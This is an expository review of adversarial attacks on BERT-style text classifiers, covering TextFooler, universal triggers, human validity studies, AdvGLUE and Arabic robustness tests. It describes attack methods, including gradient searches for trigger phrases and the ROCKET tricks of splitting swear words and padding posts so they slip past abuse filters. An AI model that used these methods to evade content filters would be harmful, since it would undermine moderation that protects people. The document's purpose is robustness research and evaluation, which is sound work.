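Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints to match human judgement. They asked people whether replacing one given word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextAttack's version of TextFooler. They also generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and chose 0.98 because raters on average agreed that the texts generated at that threshold kept their meaning. A grammar checker also rejects any change that introduces an error.

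| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | TFAdjusted without the word threshold | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | – | – |

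The success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. Most of this fall came from the word threshold. Removing only the sentence threshold raised success to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two points. Workers also found the altered film reviews harder to spot, and were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

TextFooler's rates in the table for the three review datasets are exactly those implied by the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, so the comparison probably involves two separately trained copies of BERT. That can't explain such a large fall, because the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time when Morris and colleagues ran it themselves on Rotten Tomatoes with TextFooler's original constraints.

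They also used this setup to test whether TextFooler's high success rate comes from its search method or its constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the genetic attack's search on 95.0%. With TFAdjusted's constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, but under TextFooler's constraints it needed over 40 times as many queries (3,226 against 77). Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by about 80, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints.

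### How many successful attacks are valid?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate single substitutions instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, they showed workers 100 substitutions, each in an 11-word window with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each substitution from 1 to 7 for whether it preserved the meaning.

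If an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") makes a substitution acceptable, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions were acceptable, compared with 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE had the lowest share even though its sentence-similarity check is the strictest of the four. PWWS's substitutions averaged 3.83 when workers saw only the two words but 2.70 when workers saw them in context, which suggests the dictionary often supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

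Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$, so an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 0.24² = 5.8% of the time if it changes two, and 0.24³ = 1.4% of the time if it changes three. With ten changes, the figure is less than one in a million. Averaged over the numbers of words that the attacks actually changed, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

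The 4% for TextFooler must come almost entirely from attacks that changed one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, such attacks made up 11% of the successes on AG News and 26% on Yelp. If each had changed only one word, they would contribute 2.6% and 6.2% to the total.

The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. They expect the estimate to be too generous, partly because readers are probably less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is fine on its own. They did not measure this, and clustering could have the opposite effect, since acceptable substitutions may be concentrated in texts full of words with close synonyms. Suppose that 40% of substitutions are acceptable in half of the texts and 8% in the other half. The average is still 24%,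 but two substitutions in the same text are both acceptable 8.3% of the time, and three are all acceptable 3.2% of the time.

In the most extreme case, the substitutions in a text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. If the 24% holds for attacks of every length, 24% of attacks would be valid, however many words they change. The 24% is also uncertain, because a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 16% and 33%. The ratings are therefore good evidence that most of TextFooler's successes change the meaning, but weak evidence that the share is as high as 96%.

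### What the thresholds let through and what they discard

TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift from the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original instead, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the sentence check altogether raised the success rate only from 85.0% to 88.8% on AG News and from 90.5% to 91.4% on Yelp, so the check in its usual form stops very few attacks.

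Even a correctly applied check depends on a model's similarity scores, which can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing constraints by running adversarial attacks on them directly. These errors also matter in ordinary attacks, because a search that tries hundreds of versions and keeps one that passes the check and fools the classifier may select a text that both models get wrong.

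Strict thresholds also discard some valid examples. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive with 87% confidence. Many readers would accept that change, but TFAdjusted found no permitted attack on the review. Hauser and colleagues also consider the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds too strict, because their workers accepted some substitutions that scored lower.

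A similarity threshold can also favour one attack over another. Requiring a word similarity of just 0.5 reduced BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. TextFooler already takes its candidate words from the embeddings used to measure this similarity. BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT's suggestions, few of which meet the threshold, whether or not they suit the sentence.

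Even under the strict thresholds, TFAdjusted changed BERT's prediction on 5% to 15% of the texts BERT had labelled correctly, and raters on average accepted its changes. The true share of texts with a valid adversarial example could be higher, since TFAdjusted tries only synonyms and uses a greedy search. A text for which TextFooler produced an invalid example may also have a valid one, because TextFooler stops at the first altered text that fools the classifier. Hauser and colleagues argue that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid, carefully analysed examples would be far more valuable than 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

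### A defence that uses random substitutions

Hauser and colleagues also wanted to know how many of these attacks a simple defence could stop. Their defence has one step during training and one at prediction time.

1. For each batch of training texts, the method uses gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of each text. It replaces each of them with a random neighbour whose cosine similarity is above 0.5, favouring the less similar neighbours because attacks tend to use those. It then trains the classifier on the original and altered texts together.
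2. To classify a new text, the method makes eight copies and replaces 40% of the words in each with random neighbours, leaving stop words alone. It adds up the classifier's logits for the eight copies and outputs the label with the highest total.

| Classifier | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: TextFooler success | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
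| Step 1 only | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Step 2 only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both steps | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

The first step took five and a half hours on AG News, whereas generating real adversarial examples with TextFooler and training on them took 45 hours and gave a similar success rate, 56.2%.

The results for the second step are much less convincing, because Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks on the classifier without this random step and then applied it to the finished adversarial texts. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, and leave that test to future work.

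This procedure makes the defence look good because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text only just across the decision boundary. Almost any disturbance can then push it back. Hiding 5% of the tokens at random, without using synonyms, restored the correct label for 63% of the adversarial texts on AG News. An attacker who knew about the random step could query each candidate several times, average the scores, and continue until most random versions of the text got the wrong label. The success rates below 5% don't show how well the defence would resist such an attacker, though Hauser and colleagues may be right to expect that attacking the whole system would remain difficult, since the random replacements obscure which words matter.

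### Does the label survive?

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If an attack changes "the soup was awful" to "the stew was awful", a sentiment classifier that labels the new sentence positive has still made a mistake. Ratings of whether meaning is preserved therefore overstate the number of invalid attacks if only the label matters.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to label the sentiment of short Yelp reviews. They adjusted each attack to reduce an LSTM classifier's accuracy to roughly 70 to 75%. The workers labelled 86% of unaltered reviews with their original sentiment, compared with 69% of those altered by TextFooler and 57% of those altered by HotFlip. They chose the opposite sentiment for 21% of the TextFooler reviews and 27% of the HotFlip reviews. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way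 "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. But they used only 50 texts for each attack, and the classifier they attacked was not a transformer.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants labelled film and service reviews as positive or negative without knowing which an attack had altered. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The results varied widely by attack. The table compares four of the nine attacks with Hauser and colleagues' ratings of single substitutions.

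| Attack | Acceptable single substitutions (Hauser and colleagues) | Original label kept (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Suspected of alteration (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
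| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but lead to different conclusions about TextFooler. Participants gave its texts a poor score for meaning, yet labelled them almost as accurately as unaltered texts, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Most of TextFooler's successes in this study were therefore real errors by the classifier. Participants labelled BAE's texts with 55.4% accuracy, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

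Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing a larger share of the words did not affect whether people kept the original label, though it lowered their ratings for meaning. The multiplication that Hauser and colleagues use would therefore be a poor guide to how many texts keep their label. These results cover only sentiment and texts of at most 50 words.

The dataset that accompanies *TCAB* contains 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT and two similar transformers, made with twelve attack methods on sentiment texts and abusive comments. Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale. The texts kept their original label in 48% to 52% of cases on the three sentiment datasets, and in about 81% on the three datasets of abusive comments.

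The sentiment figures are lower than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues at least partly because of how the ratings are scored. Asthana and colleagues count a positive or negative label as lost if the median rating is neutral, whereas participants forced to choose between positive and negative will often pick the original label by chance. Neither study supports a single validity rate for all tasks. Swapping in a near-synonym can easily make praise lukewarm, but an abusive comment probably stays abusive after a small change.

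Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, asked people to rate how close TextFooler's texts are to the originals, on a scale from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for customer reviews from Trustpilot. Only 17% of the film review pairs and 10% of the Trustpilot pairs counted as very close.

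Some of the changes were odd. TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain" in a review about cables imported "from the us and china", and "bill" with the French word "lois" in another. Changes to names made the ratings significantly worse, but names, wrong inflections and foreign words together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. New constraints against all three produced better texts in a further human evaluation. But the ratings are noisy. Where three people rated the same pair, all three agreed on only 14% of the film reviews and 7% of the customer reviews.

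### Can a program spot the altered texts?

If altered texts look odd to people, a program might detect them too. Asthana and colleagues trained detectors on a fine-tuned BERT's representation of each text, together with features such as unusual punctuation, awkward phrasing and the victim model's gradients. The detectors distinguished altered from unaltered texts with an average accuracy of 91.7%. They also identified the attack 66.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing among the twelve options.

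Rare words are one likely clue. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed had a median of 736 occurrences, while their replacements had a median of 18. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344.

The detectors were trained and tested on the same attacks, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would detect a new one. The data also contained equal numbers of examples from each class, unlike a real stream of messages. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are adversarial and the detector is right 91.7% of the time on both adversarial and ordinary messages. It would catch about 92 of the attacks and raise about 8,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

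### Does an attacker need to write well?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that someone posting abuse has to get past the filter and deliver the message, and can do both with obvious tampering. In one of their examples, the attacker puts a space in the middle of a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end of the post. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fooling the filter, preserving the harmful message and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, and small changes and fluent writing as secondary. By this standard, a serious attack must preserve the message but can be ungrammatical or look suspicious.

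They built a simple attack, ROCKET, from tricks of this kind. It adds harmless words to a text, then misspells or splits random words until the filter lets the text through. It uses only the filter's decisions. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78. That comparison may not hold elsewhere, since Asthana and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded 83% of the time on tweets from the same collection. Against spam filters, tested on emails from the SpamAssassin collection, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time and TextFooler 0.2%.

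Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. A 2025 post on Dyrmishi's website, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, illustrates this with the message "You have win the lottery. Click here claim your prize." Many filters might miss it, but most people would hesitate to click. A scammer has to persuade the reader after getting past the filter, so clumsy wording makes the scam less likely to work. It matters much less for insults, because a stray space in a swear word doesn't stop the reader from understanding it.

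## What can attacks tell developers about a model's weaknesses?

Developers can attack their own classifiers to find out what needs fixing, but they need more than a success rate. If they know only that TextFooler flips 80% of a classifier's predictions, they don't know which words the classifier relies on, which kinds of text fail, or why. The remedy depends on the cause. If the classifier has picked up a misleading pattern from its training data, the developer can change the data. If misspellings make the tokenizer split words into meaningless fragments, cleaning the text first may be enough. If neither explains the failures, the developer may need a different pre-trained model.

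To separate these causes, a developer has to vary one and hold the others fixed, for instance by training several models on the same data. Few of the experiments described so far did this.

### One phrase for every input

TextFooler finds a separate change for each text, so a developer who runs it gets thousands of changes that may have little in common. A universal trigger is a single word or phrase that fools the classifier on almost any text, so it points to some general weakness.

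Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for triggers with gradients. Let $t$ be a text, $t_{adv}$ the trigger placed in front of it, and $\tilde{y}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the classifier $f$ gives $\tilde{y}$ a higher probability. The search minimises the average loss over all the texts in a dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

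$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

1. The attack puts a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. For each position $i$ in the trigger, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$, averaged over the batch. Call this $\bar{g}_i$.
3. It scores every word in the vocabulary, with embedding $e'$, by $(e' - e_i) \cdot \bar{g}_i$. This is HotFlip's estimate of how a swap changes the loss, and here the lowest score is best.
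4. It tries the most promising words on the batch, keeps the triggers with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process with more texts.

Averaging across reviews makes the trigger universal, because a word that helps the attack on one review but hurts it on another scores low. The search needs white-box access, but anyone can then use the trigger without querying the model.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM trained on film reviews. They excluded sentiment words from the search for triggers, because a sentiment classifier should react to words like "amazing". The search found the three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. These drops show that the network has a weakness, but the three words give a developer little idea of what it is.

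### Shortcuts in inference data

The triggers for SNLI, an inference dataset of sentence pairs, were easier to interpret. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the front of the second sentence in each pair. They used the gradients of two networks, ESIM and DA, to find the triggers, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search to test whether the triggers would transfer. All three are older designs than transformers.

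| Correct label | Added word | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy | DA-ELMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Follows | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Follows | "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neither | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neither | "nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradicts | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradicts | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

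Adding "nobody" to the front of sentences that follow from the first made DA label 99.43% of them as contradictions. "Nobody" arguably changes a sentence's meaning, even where it makes the sentence ungrammatical, but adding "championship", which negates nothing, was just as damaging.

Wallace and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. Crowd workers wrote SNLI's second sentences, and a worker who has to contradict a caption can easily write that nobody is doing what it describes. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $k$:

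$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, k) = \log \frac{p(k \mid w)}{p(k)}$$

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are, that word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with contradiction is log(0.9/0.333), or about 1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of all.

They also ran the test in reverse, adding words with very high PMI for contradiction to second sentences that follow from the first. DA's accuracy on these sentences fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". They chose the words by counting alone, without using gradients or querying the model. Because the counts predicted which words would fool the classifier, this result is much better evidence of a shortcut in the data than the triggers alone.

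The triggers were much less effective on contradictions, but this doesn't show that the networks understood them. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this shortcut, because no single word will increase the overlap in every pair. Universal triggers can therefore miss weaknesses that depend on the particular input. Word counts also don't explain every trigger. When Wallace and colleagues attacked systems that find answers in a paragraph, triggers built from high-PMI words did little better than a simple baseline.

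*Unpacking the Resilience of …* (2024) reports the same pattern for another inference model, with large drops in accuracy for "follows" and "neither" and a smaller drop for contradictions. Further training on data that included adversarial examples restored the model to nearly its original accuracy.

### Triggers that read like English

A filter could easily catch a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to find triggers that look natural. They start from the same gradient search but keep only words that fit common patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalise phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a high perplexity, meaning that it finds them improbable. The search maximises

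$$\text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

The weight is small because the classifier's loss ranged from 0 to 5 and perplexity from 0 to 100,000. The constant does not affect the choice of trigger.

The search produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best triggers of this kind cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 4%. Triggers such as "wondrously radiant vitality" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

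The triggers found by Arockiaraj and colleagues are more readable, but they are worse evidence of a weakness because they can include sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues excluded. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film is at best mixed, so "negative" is not clearly a wrong answer. Gradients also hardly matter once sentiment words are allowed. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging combination produced "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11%, compared with 9% for the original gradient search.

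The reviews whose classification the trigger did not change may be more informative. Several first criticise the film and then praise it. One calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still" heartwarming. Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier has learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still". A developer could test this by moving the trigger to the end of the review.

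They also retrained the classifier over 100 rounds, each time generating new triggers and adding them to the training texts. Accuracy on negative reviews with triggers rose from 3% to 49%, and accuracy without triggers rose from 82% to 84%. (The abstract gives the starting point as 12%, which is the figure from the separate experiment with grammatical triggers.) The best result came from training only on texts with triggers. When the training data also included the original texts, accuracy with triggers reached only 33%.

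The retrained classifier still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong. Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the weakness came from the dataset, not the model, but retraining can't establish that because new data can also compensate for a flaw in the model. They would have needed something like the PMI test, or a second kind of model trained on the same reviews, to identify the source.

### Testing the neighbours of test sentences

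All these tests start from test-set sentences, a tiny sample of what people might write. A classifier may give the same answer for "film" and "movie" in a test sentence but not in a similar sentence outside the set. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) looks for such cases by changing each sentence twice.

The first change creates neighbours of the test sentence by replacing a few words with ones that a language model rates as plausible. A neighbour may mean something quite different from the original. The second change swaps one word in the neighbour for a synonym and has to preserve the neighbour's meaning. If this swap flips the prediction, Zhang and colleagues call the neighbour a vulnerable example.

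In one test sentence, a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". When "musicals" replaces "grease", the classifier gives the sentence a 60% probability of being negative. When "unhealthy" also replaces "bad", it gives the sentence a 67% probability of being positive.

Zhang and colleagues used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They tested ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist swaps from a fixed synonym list. The double-perturbation search could replace up to six words before the synonym swap, but replaced about 1.3 on average.

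| Classifier | Genetic attack success | BAE success | Sentences with a vulnerable neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.0% | 61.5% | 98.7% |
| Small transformer | 73.0% | 74.3% | 98.0% |
| Small transformer, robustly trained | 56.0% | 71.6% | 96.2% |
| Convolutional network | 62.0% | 71.0% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network, robustly trained | 23.0% | 64.4% | 96.0% |

Robust training cut the genetic attack's success rate against the convolutional network from 62% to 23%, yet almost every test sentence still had a vulnerable neighbour. Some of these neighbours do not reveal real errors, because the synonym swap changes the sentiment. When people judged 100 of the successful cases, their judgements matched the sentiment label for 71% of the neighbours and 85% of the original sentences. If the 71% applies to the robustly trained transformer, about 68% of its test sentences still have a neighbour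 that changes the model's prediction without changing the sentiment.

The test is also very demanding, because the model fails if it misclassifies even one neighbour among thousands. Suppose that changing "film" to "movie" always lowers the probability of "positive" by two points. The swap flips only sentences whose probability starts between 50% and 52%, but a search through thousands of neighbours has a good chance of finding one. The 96% therefore means that almost every test sentence has a vulnerable sentence close to it, but it doesn't measure how often a user would write one.

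The same method can measure bias, and here Zhang and colleagues average over the neighbours instead of looking for the worst one. For a pair of words $p$, such as "actor" and "actress", the bias is

$$B_p = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ f(x \oplus p) - f(x) \right]$$

where $f$ is the probability of "positive" and $x \oplus p$ is the sentence $x$ with the second word in place of the first. A value near zero means that the swap makes no difference on average.

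To test whether the method could reveal hidden bias, they kept only sentences in which swapping the gendered words changed an LSTM's output by less than half a percentage point. They built 2.3 million neighbours from the 34 sentences that remained. For most word pairs, the LSTM rated neighbours with the female word more positively. For "actor" and "actress", the two original sentences showed a slight bias towards the male word, but 141,780 neighbours showed a bias towards the female word. Training on extra copies of the data with the genders swapped reduced the bias and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

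Two sentences are too few to measure bias, and generating 141,780 variations on them doesn't fix this, because the variations are not independent observations. Starting from two other sentences might give a different figure.

### Fixed diagnostic sets

Running these searches on every new model takes work, and the results are hard to compare. Developers can instead use a fixed set of adversarial texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces one such set, AdvGLUE, built from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions and three forms of inference. AdvGLUE combines 14 attack methods and has 4,978 test examples, some produced by automatic attacks and others written by hand to be difficult.

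Wang and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa (a later model based on BERT) and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only examples that fooled all three. They dropped word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four workers agreed on the original label. On the sentiment task, filtering reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%.

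The abstract reports that around 90% of the attacks' examples changed the meaning or misled the human annotators, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support this. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, mostly for failing to fool all three models or for changing too many words, neither of which makes an example invalid. The crowd workers' labels then ruled out roughly 50% to 70% of the rest. That rate is still high, and it fits the evidence in the previous section better than 90% does.

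Misspellings survived the filtering best. On MNLI, 13% of TextBugger's successful examples made it into the set, compared with 2% of TextFooler's.

| Model (large version) | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typos | Synonyms | Distractions | Hand-written inference (ANLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
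| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 42.2 | 17.1 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 22.8 |

The breakdown by attack is more useful to a developer than the average. DeBERTa did fairly well on typos but misclassified more than half of the distraction examples, which add irrelevant material such as a random web address or "and true is true" repeated five times. The low scores on ANLI are harder to interpret. People wrote these examples from scratch to fool a model, so there is no unaltered version to compare them with, and they may simply be harder questions.

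BERT and RoBERTa were also at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had selected examples that fooled other copies of them. This can't fully explain low scores, since ELECTRA wasn't used in the selection and scored below RoBERTa.

Newer models have an advantage on AdvGLUE because nobody searched for examples that fool them in particular. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists scores from February 2026 of 76.7 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 50.3 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The two models are similar in size but score about 26 points apart, so being newer and larger than BERT doesn't guarantee a high score. The page doesn't give their accuracy on unaltered texts, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the attacks. Entries from April 2026 in Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on AdvGLUE (Adversarial Evaluation)*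 appear to show accuracy 10 to 24 points lower than on unaltered texts, compared with a drop of 32 points for DeBERTa in 2021.

AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, also relies on older attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses it to test compressed language models by measuring how much their accuracy drops between the original and altered texts.

### When a diagnosis misleads

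*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a 93.75% success rate. The paper describes RoBERTa and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) as remarkably resilient, with attack success rates of 0%.

The BERT result comes from 100 sentences in SST-2. BERT labelled 48 correctly, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those, a success rate of 45/48, or 93.75%, by the standard definition, despite the formula mentioned earlier. SST-2 has two labels, so BERT's 48% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve. The fine-tuned BERT that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 92.7% accuracy on the same dataset.

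The paper describes the models as pre-trained and reports no fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, BERT's classification layer has random weights, so its labels are arbitrary. That would explain the 48%. It would also make the attack result uninformative, because flipping an arbitrary label is not evidence that BERT misreads altered reviews.

RoBERTa's perfect record is based on only seven texts, the ones it got right out of 20, and the attack failed on all of them. The test used BERT-Attack instead of TextFooler, and according to the methods section, the task was answering questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, instead of classifying reviews. With so few attempts, zero successes are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 35%. Another table in the paper lists RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20%, which would leave only four texts to attack and raise that limit to 53%.

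A model can also resist every attack by ignoring its input. A sentiment classifier that always answers "negative" has an attack success rate of zero, and its accuracy equals the share of negative texts. The figures don't rule out similar behavior in RoBERTa or in Flan-T5, which was right only 35% of the time. Ranking the three models would require normal clean accuracy from each on the same task, and the same attack run on the same several hundred texts.

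A weak attack can be just as misleading. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam in text messages, with 98.75% accuracy. They then altered a few spam messages in preset ways, writing "netw0rk cust0mer", adding spaces and appending "Thanks for your time." None of the messages got past the filter. Hummel and colleagues call this a controlled test, not a full attack, but still conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether a model handles images or text. Their image attacks used gradients to search for damaging changes, while their text edits involved no search, so the experiment can't show whether the type of data or the strength of the attack made the difference.

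### Does any of this hold outside English?

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, fine-tuned five models from the BERT family on the same Arabic tweets, labelled positive or negative. Three are specifically for Arabic, and two (mBERT and XLM-T) are multilingual. The table gives their accuracy before and after six attacks.

| Model | Clean | Vowel marks | Lookalike letters | Dialect spelling | Words proposed by AraBERT | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
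|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 71% | 74% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% | 48% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

As in English, clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. AraBERT and XLM-T both started at 94%, but inserting vowel marks reduced AraBERT to 2% and XLM-T to 65%. The ranking also depends on the attack. AraBERT did worst against vowel marks but best against words generated by AraBERT itself. This fits what Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected about BERT in English.

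The paraphrase results are less convincing. Alajmi and colleagues produced the paraphrases with a summarisation model. Their example shortens "a friend is one who consoles you in times of hardship" to "the friend in times of hardship". They checked similarity only with automatic scores, which were low. Lost meaning can't fully explain the results, because vague paraphrases should leave accuracy near 50% with two balanced classes, and all five models scored between 11% and 28%. Perhaps many paraphrases reversed the sentiment, or the selection favoured ones that fooled the models.

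English tests could not have revealed the weakness to vowel marks. Arabic writers usually leave these marks out, and the fine-tuning tweets contained none. But all five models were fine-tuned on the same data and MARBERT still scored 94%, so the difference must come from something else, such as the tokenizer or the pre-training text. MARBERT's pre-training included many untidy tweets, which Alajmi and colleagues think helped it handle lookalike letters.

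Training AraBERT on attacked texts raised its accuracy on tweets with added vowel marks only from 2% to 23%. The original tweets had no vowel marks, so a developer could undo the attack completely by deleting the marks before the text reaches the classifier.

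## How does adversarial training use attacks to improve a model?

Deleting stray vowel marks completely fixes a classifier's weakness to them, but no clean-up step can undo the replacement of one ordinary word with another. Developers usually defend against word swaps by changing how they train the classifier. In adversarial training, they alter the training inputs to raise the classifier's error, keep the original labels, and train the classifier on the results.

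### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training texts low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers and replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering it. For text, this min-max objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

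Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over texts $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a source $D$. The set $S(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the constraints allow, including $x$ itself.

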